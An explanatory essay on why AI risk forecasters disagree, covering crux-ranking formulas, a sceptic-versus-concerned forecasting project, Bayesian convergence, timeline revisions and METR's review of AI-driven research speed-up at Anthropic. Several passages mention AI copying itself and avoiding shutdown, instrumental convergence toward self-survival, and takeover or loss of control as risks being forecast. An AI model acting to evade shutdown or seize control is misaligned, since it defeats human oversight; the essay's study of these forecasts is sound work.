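
The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. To compare them, Rosenberg and colleagues needed to measure how much each answer would matter. Call the main question U and the possible crux C. The simplest measure is the average size of the change in someone's forecast once they learn the answer to C:

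expected change = P(C) × |P(U if C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U if not C) − P(U)|

In one example, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her catastrophe forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The expected size of her change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points. The possible rise and fall cancel out on average, as they should, because if Alice expected to end up higher, she would have reason to raise her forecast now.

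Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version called value of information:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the improvement a forecaster should expect in their logarithmic accuracy score from replacing an old forecast p with a new one q, assuming q is right. For Alice, the crux's value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum.

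They chose logarithms because they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more important than one from 15% to 18%. Their formula only partly reflects this, because the move from 15% to 18%, which is 30 times as large in percentage points, still scores about nine times as high. It therefore makes sense to compare the sceptics' cruxes with the most that a sceptic could learn, rather than with the concerned group's raw scores.

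A question can be informative to two people without bringing them together, so there is a separate measure, value of discrimination:

disagreement between forecasts a and b = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [p × disagreement if C + (1 − p) × disagreement if not C]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. On average, the two should end up closer if the result is positive and further apart if it is negative.

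### What would change their minds

The question that would most narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. Counting two slightly different wordings together, this question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

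For the pair with the median score on this question, Rosenberg and colleagues give the full calculation, using the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Chance METR finds this | Catastrophe, now | Catastrophe, if yes | Catastrophe, if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The compromise probability is 22%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a narrowing of 1.2 percentage points in the 22.7-point gap between Blake and Yael. Averaging the gaps directly gives a narrowing of about 1.0 point.

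Almost all of the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing. If METR does find these abilities, the gap grows to 30 percentage points. The expected narrowing also depends on using 22% as the chance that METR finds them, instead of Yael's own 31.5%. By Yael's own probabilities, Yael's average forecast after the answer is still 22.9%, so Yael expects no narrowing. A crux of this kind brings people together on average only because at least one of them is wrong about how likely it is. Another pair disagreed much more about the METR question, with probabilities of 1% and 55%, and answering it was expected to remove 23% of their disagreement.

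The table below gives group medians for several questions with a 2030 deadline. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers within a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
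| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

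Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be far less worried if leading alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend, were far less worried too. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all in that case, and for the median pair, learning whether those researchers had become less worried would increase disagreement by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that only good evidence would persuade people whose reasoning they trusted, and weren't planning to follow them blindly. But if each side discounts the other's experts, it won't be persuaded much when those experts change their minds.

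Economic growth and several AI capabilities were surprisingly poor cruxes. The concerned group gave AI a 65% chance of becoming a competent programmer by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 70%. The sceptics were also more confident that AI would solve new mathematical problems. If it did, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so AI's recent results in mathematics probably wouldn't have persuaded many sceptics.

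Participants sometimes disagreed even about whether an outcome should raise or lower their estimate of risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would raise existential risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Some took fast growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

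These answers are unreliable, partly because most came from "flash" forecasts, on which participants spent about ten minutes. In one flash forecast, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if two AI disasters happened in a row, the later one deadlier. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, their median was 17%, below their starting forecast. People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

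The institute has also looked for more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build trees of linked forecasting questions. An expert starts with an event that would change their view of AI risk, then names the later events that would matter if it happened and those that would matter if it didn't, and continues until the tree reaches the question of extinction by 2100. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts. By their estimates, the questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

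That is a large improvement, though the popular questions may have been easy to beat, since they weren't written to predict extinction. The result also reflects what a few superforecasters found informative, and the 2023 project showed that concerned experts may care about different events. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened the four most informative questions to the public, along with forecasts of extinction conditional on each.

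### Closer estimates over a thousand years

Both sides in the 2023 project expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

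At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
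| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because each is the median of a different set of answers. The groups therefore disagree more about when AI might do great harm than about whether it ever will. The concerned group seems to expect a single dangerous transition, with little risk afterwards. The sceptics seem to expect a lower risk that lasts for centuries, and they see more danger in the 22nd century than the concerned group does.

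The two groups remained far apart on extinction. The median chance that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics. The closer totals do not mean that the sceptics expect the same catastrophe later, because wellbeing can fall below 4 without anyone dying. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group (4% against 2%) that human misuse of AI would cause such a fall by 2100. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, so these totals are better evidence of how participants think than of the actual risk.

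### A joint statement by two opposing camps

Debate can also show that two sides disagree about fewer things than they thought. In 2025, members of the AI Futures Project wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose work emphasises the slow spread of technology. The two sides shared the near-term expectations described earlier. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

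The two camps still disagreed about how likely strong AGI is to arrive. In the terms of the 2023 project, its arrival should be a good crux for them, because they give it different probabilities but agree that it would change a lot. They could agree that it would be abnormal and still disagree about whether it would be catastrophic. The statement doesn't include forecasts from before and after the discussion, so we can't tell whether writing it changed anyone's mind.

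### Why the disagreement lasts

The 2023 project gives fairly good evidence that lack of time and poor understanding weren't the main reasons for the disagreement. After a median of 80 hours, the sceptics could summarise most of the concerned group's arguments, and they still gave catastrophe about one chance in 800. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" elsewhere. "Moderate" seems fairer, because some people change their minds only after years in a field. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed a gap in the sceptics' understanding. Their account of the concerned view left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list of its best arguments, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

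Unfamiliarity with the arguments may matter more among AI researchers in general. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may read more about them. The 2023 sceptics learned the arguments and stayed sceptical, which suggests that familiarity alone is not enough to make people worry.

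Selection is harder to rule out. The 2023 organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of that gap is weak evidence of how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The tournament didn't select people for extreme views, and its participants didn't converge either, so deliberate selection can't be the whole explanation. But people who already fear AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers, and neither project could separate the effect of who enters the field from the effect of what they learn afterwards. Tracking people's forecasts from before they enter the field would help separate the two.

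The groups disagree about how fast the world will change, as shown by their dates for AI becoming the dominant force and their forecasts of economic growth. The sceptics expected delays from robotics, the slow adoption of new technology and a "long tail" of tasks that still need people. Some of this disagreement will be testable by 2030. For instance, the concerned group gave a 15% chance that the computing needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month, and the sceptics gave 2%. But different expectations for the next few years explain only part of the gap between their risk estimates. Even if METR found the dangerous abilities described in the forecasting question, the concerned group's median risk estimate would be 25% and the sceptics' would be 1%.

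The remaining explanation is that the groups start from different base rates and assign the burden of proof differently. Sceptics start from humanity's survival over hundreds of thousands of years and argue that extinction would require a long chain of unlikely events. Concerned participants start from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived and argue that survival would require a long chain of successes. Both arguments can look modest yet give very different answers. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 25% chance, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 95% chance, the probability of extinction is about 23%.

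Readers of the institute's summary argued about which side had to prove its case. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is good reason to make them, and that failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign of a weak argument. That reply has some force, but the forecasters earned those records on short-range questions, where history is a much better guide than it may be for an unprecedented technology.

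The existing data can't show which starting point is better, or even whether each group reasons this way about every subject. Another reader pointed out that someone who trusts long theoretical arguments only when they concern AI may be defending a favourite idea. Rosenberg and colleagues propose running similar collaborations on other subjects to see whether the same habits appear, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately.

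## When new evidence narrows a disagreement and when it does not

Debate moved very few of the forecasters in the 2022 and 2023 projects, but evidence about AI has kept arriving since then. In principle, evidence can bring people together even if they start from very different base rates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the size of each revision:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

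The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose one group gives a 90% chance that present methods suffice for AGI, and another gives 10%. A new model then does something that is twice as likely if present methods suffice as if they don't. The first group's odds rise from 9:1 to 18:1, or 94.7%. The second group's odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or 18.2%, so the groups are still about 77 percentage points apart. Five such independent observations multiply the odds by 32 and bring the groups to 99.7% and 78%. It takes ten to bring them within one point of each other.

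Independent observations are hard to find. If a model sets records on five benchmarks in a week, that is closer to one observation than to five, because whatever improved it on one test probably helped on the others. If two competing hypotheses predicted a result equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their forecast. Every camp expected language models to keep improving on tests, so most new records have a ratio close to 1.

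Evidence that both sides accept can widen a disagreement. Suppose a sceptic gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, a worried forecaster gives it 20%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the sceptic moves to about 1% and the worried forecaster to about 71%, so the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

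### When opinions have to merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who apply Bayes' rule to the same endless stream of observations will eventually make nearly the same predictions about everything still to come, as long as neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. As the observations accumulate, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks towards zero, and both people are certain in advance that this will happen.

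The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Someone who starts with a probability of one in a million needs about 20 independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, to reach even odds, and no amount of evidence will change a starting probability of zero. The theorem also applies only to what the two people will observe, so they can still disagree about what their observations mean.

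Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that such a disagreement can last forever if people are unsure how to interpret the evidence. Suppose an AI attempts an endless series of unfamiliar tasks and succeeds at 70% of them. Everyone learns this rate precisely and expects it to continue, as Blackwell and Dubins would predict. But nobody knows what success rate to expect if present methods suffice for AGI, or if they don't. The group that is 90% confident that present methods suffice might consider a 70% success rate three times as likely if they do, and move to 96.4%. The group at 10% might consider that rate equally likely either way, and stay at 10%. Even if it accepted the first group's ratio, it would move only to 25%. More tasks would only confirm the 70% rate, which everyone already accepts, so the whole series counts as a single observation.

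Forecasters arguing about language models are much closer to the second case. They mostly accept the same test scores but have no agreed way to tell generalisation from sophisticated pattern-matching.

### What a run of revisions suggests

As explained earlier with Alice, a forecaster who expects next month's news to raise a probability should raise it today. A coherent forecaster therefore expects future revisions to average zero when weighted by how likely they are, though a move up and a move down need not be equally likely.

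A forecaster who reasons well will normally push back their expected date for AGI many times by small amounts, as long as nothing much happens. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive in the next 20 years and considers every moment equally likely. The average arrival date is then ten years away. There is a 95% chance that the first year passes without AGI, in which case the average date moves half a year later. If AGI does arrive that year, the date moves about 9.5 years earlier. The two possible changes balance exactly, since 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.05 × 9.5.

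A long run of revisions toward earlier dates is more suspicious. The forecaster may have adjusted too little each time, or may have met several real surprises. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an example from early 2026. Its author found the coding models Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 well above his expectations, but gave this little weight because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. One surprise could easily be noise, but a second in the same direction suggests that the expectation was too low.

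### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more publicly than most forecasters. In its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, coding agents would start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI would pass the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence would follow by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's essay *Introducing AI 2027*. The essay's subtitle began "Or maybe 2028", and Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

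| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | co-wrote a scenario set in 2027 | superhuman coder in 2030 | first version of the model |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 | rebuilt model, with less help from partly capable AI |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
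| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 | Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030 | new methods, little change in dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

According to the AI Futures Project, the forecast timelines lengthened in December more because of repairs to the model than because of news about AI. Kokotajlo noticed that the new dates conflicted with his intuition, but he decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model. Others had lengthened their timelines during 2025 for different reasons. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian article based on reporting in The Guardian, quotes the risk specialist Malcolm Murray, who said that many people had done so as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Kokotajlo also wrote that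 progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Enough people misread the change that the AI Futures Project published a clarification in January 2026.

By April, the direction had reversed. Besides Kokotajlo's change to the required horizon, he and his colleagues cited METR's revised measurements and the results for three new models. This evidence persuaded Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. The coding tool Claude Code had also reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

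They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research soon. If nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must count slightly in its favour that some did. This correctly applies the rule that possible revisions balance out. In the comments on the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster first said his views fell between the authors' views, then withdrew this after checking his numbers and admitted that his views weren't very stable.

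In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier, but that they felt more confident. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he had supplied many of the inputs to all three, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements. The authors also changed what they were forecasting, and their dates now assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Someone who thinks governments might slow AI development would therefore expect later dates, even if they shared the authors' views about the technology.

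Three months later, all the authors moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 in response to METR's report. Lifland had twice set his dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. That had helped him in 2025, but this time the mistake seems to have been in the other direction.

In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was running at about 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In November, they calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the August figure combined many measures, including revenue and public attention, while the November figure covers only how much AI is speeding up AI research.

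### What METR found at Anthropic

Before November, outsiders mostly had to judge the speed of AI research from released models and what companies chose to publish. Surveys of staff did not help much. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

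METR's researchers had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

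The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress was "around twice" as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

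Unreleased models substantially affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. METR's estimate included these newer models, so it was higher than the estimate of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Someone with data on only the public models could still have argued that the pace had jumped once in the spring without changing lastingly.

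METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but thought that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom made important contributions alone. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

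Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where users of the best internal model estimated that they were working at about 12 times their normal productivity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

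The 1.7x speed-up that surprised the AI Futures Project follows from two of METR's figures:

speed-up due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (acceleration − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Other reasonable inputs give much less surprising results. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. An acceleration of 1.4 would imply a speed-up of about 1.3 from AI, and METR's lower figure of 1.3 would imply 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR suggests that the all-developer figure could be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The baseline is also uncertain,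 because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, where AI has probably improved the most.

The AI Futures Project's August model put the odds of a 1.7x speed-up at about 1:24 at best. By Bayes' rule, METR's findings would have to be about 24 times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it was not to bring those odds to even. If they were ten times as likely, the chance would rise only to 29%. The AI Futures Project instead kept only the simulations that matched 1.7x, which treats the estimate as nearly exact. It may have been right to abandon the August odds, because a model that nobody had tested on this question didn't deserve such confidence. But in that case, much of the revision came from losing confidence in the model, and less of it came from METR's data than the size of the change suggests.

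### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, though METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed list of data METR had seen. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms which findings depended on redacted evidence.

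Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by AP, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable if the speed-up is dangerous, but it also means that Anthropic is least willing to publish the evidence most likely to persuade a sceptic.

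Outsiders therefore have to update on METR's judgement rather than on most of the data behind it. Suppose two readers both gave a 20% chance that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by at least half. One thinks METR's conclusion is six times as likely if this is true as if it is false, and moves to 60%. The other worries that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation and that the index favours tidy tasks, so she considers the conclusion only 1.5 times as likely and moves to 27%. The report leaves them 33 points apart because they trust METR to different degrees.

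Publishing all the evidence would have narrowed that gap but might not have closed it. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. There was also some disagreement within METR's team, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

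Data from other companies can support the opposite conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's disclosures about how well AI does their own work. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and AI can complete only much shorter ones than it can on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published anything as detailed.

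Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do alone in an ordinary research job. His evidence is much weaker against METR's finding that progress has sped up, because METR attributes most of AI's contribution to assistance, which doesn't require AI to finish long tasks alone. His evidence matters more for the step from a doubled pace to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which requires AI to take over the messy work as well.

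### Who moved, who had expected it, and who changed the test

People who think present methods are enough had little to revise after the 2025 and 2026 results in coding and mathematics, because they had expected something of the kind. The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, which the language model Claude proved together with Levent Alpoge. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Very few people had expected such a result in 2026, and top forecasters had put the chance of it at 5%.

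That proof ended one disagreement. The panel experts who had given AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 did better, by a factor of at least 2.7, than those who had given it 30% or less. Because the question had clear criteria and a proof is either valid or not, people could accept the answer without agreeing about architecture.

The result is weaker evidence about whether a component is missing. Someone who thinks language models lack continual learning, for instance, could have expected them to do well on self-contained problems with checkable answers. Dwarkesh Patel holds roughly this view, and *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, discusses him among the people who updated towards shorter timelines after METR's report. People can make such an update and still think a component is missing. If AI doubles the speed of research, people may find that component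 in half the time, so the same evidence can bring forward both camps' dates without narrowing their disagreement about architecture.

Language models' progress somewhat surprised Steven Byrnes, but he kept his view that a different design would win, and his test of a billion-dollar company still applies.

People who doubt the intelligence explosion responded to METR's report in different ways. Gary Marcus had already called AI 2027 a work of fiction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that some observers who used to be more sceptical partly changed their minds after the report. Another sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". That is a fair complaint given the redactions, and someone can make it while accepting that Anthropic has sped up.

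thezvi barely moved, and was annoyed that others moved so far. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and about six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x with its Opus 5.5 model. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asked. His point is the rule about predictable revisions: people who expected METR to confirm the companies' account should have moved before it did. But there was also a good reason to wait, since the companies have an interest in sounding fast and METR doesn't. His own estimate was that a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, so he ended up with a later date than the forecasters he was criticising for being slow.

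Some people changed the test instead of the forecast. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, told The Guardian that "AGI" made sense as a term when systems could only play chess or Go but means less now that they are fairly general, according to HotNews.ro. Naam wants to replace benchmark horizons with records of real work. The AI Futures Project has lowered the horizon it requires, added other measures, and moved its headline from coders to researchers. These changes are all reasonable, but they make forecasters' records harder to judge, because a forecaster who changes the test after seeing the results can avoid being wrong. Naam's proposal at least uses a quantity that OpenAI could publish again next year.

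### Earlier dates have not meant closer dates

Most published medians have moved earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier by December 2024. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI has fallen from 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even for criteria that include robotics. That fits the combined Metaculus and Manifold forecast of 2030 that the AI Futures Project cited in December 2025, though the forecast on Metaculus' stronger question alone was 2033. In November 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

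Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because independent methods have moved in the same direction. The methods differ, but the people using them aren't independent. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and model builders all saw ChatGPT in late 2022, and many of them read one another's forecasts. Their agreement is therefore closer to one shared observation than to three separate ones. The AI Impacts team also invited a wider group in 2023, so part of the change in the survey medians could come from a different mix of respondents.

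In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues describe the change as "compression", and the figures they give are medians that have moved closer to the present. Medians can move without the range of forecasts narrowing, though the word might suggest otherwise. If one forecaster moves from 2040 to 2030 and another from 2060 to 2050, they are still 20 years apart.

The spread between forecasts also depends on how it is measured. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 10 years and another in 40, and both then halve their estimates, to 5 and 20. The gap falls from 30 years to 15, but the second forecaster still expects to wait four times as long as the first. Some narrowing in years is almost automatic as forecast dates get closer to the present, because a forecaster who already expects AGI next year has little room to move the date earlier.

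The best-known forecasts show little sign of narrowing, whether we compare them by the number of years between them or by the ratio of the waits they predict. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra's revised median was 2040 and the AI Impacts median was 2060, so the waits were 18 and 38 years. In 2026, the AI Futures Project put AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at around 2028, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050, so the waits were about 2 and 24 years. The gap grew from 20 years to 22, and the longer wait went from about twice the shorter one to more than ten times. This comparison is crude because the definitions differ, the panel answered several months before METR's report, and some individuals already had much earlier dates in 2022. Still, falling medians are not enough to show that the whole range has narrowed. The best evidence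 would come from asking the same people the same question every year and publishing the full spread of their answers.

Disagreement has narrowed in at least one small group. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher were a year or more apart, but by November they both expected it in 2027. They share a model, a definition and a way of reading METR's data, which is close to the situation where Bayes' rule should bring forecasts together. They still disagree about how quickly the next milestone will follow.

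### Why risk estimates barely follow

There is much less evidence about how risk forecasts have changed since 2023, and there are good reasons to expect them to respond less to news about capability. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and ended with a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. If nearly all of that risk comes from AI this capable, learning for certain that it will arrive would raise the sceptic's estimate to only 0.12 ÷ 0.9, or 0.13%. The median concerned participant gave 88% and 20%, and would go to about 23%. Perfect news about capability would leave them slightly further apart than before. (The figures combine medians from separate questions, so they are approximate.)

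News about when AGI will arrive matters more for estimates of near-term risk than for long-term ones. Someone who moves AGI from 2035 to 2028 has to raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, even if their estimate for 2100 stays the same. The most alarming statements of November 2026 are mostly about near-term risk. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. Lifland worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mother Jones notes that even most people who fear AI takeover think the worst risks are more likely to be a few years away.

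These warnings are hard to compare with earlier forecasts because most of them lack a probability or a clearly defined event. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use "losing control" as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. The people giving the warnings were also already worried before the report. Their alarm shows that they now expect the danger sooner, but it doesn't show that any sceptics have changed their minds about how likely it is.

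METR assessed acceleration and risk separately. On the same day as its report on acceleration, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's researchers, who had seen more of the evidence than anyone else outside the company, were persuaded that research was speeding up but not that the July models were dangerous.

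## How a long-range forecast can be scored

When neither debate nor evidence settles a disagreement, forecasters can still compare their records. For a yes-or-no question, the two most common scores are:

Brier score = (f − x)²

logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happens, or −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't

The Brier score for a single forecast is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

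Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If someone believes an event is 70% likely, their expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which is lowest at f = 0.7. If the penalty were the distance between f and x, their expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1, so they would do best by exaggerating their confidence.

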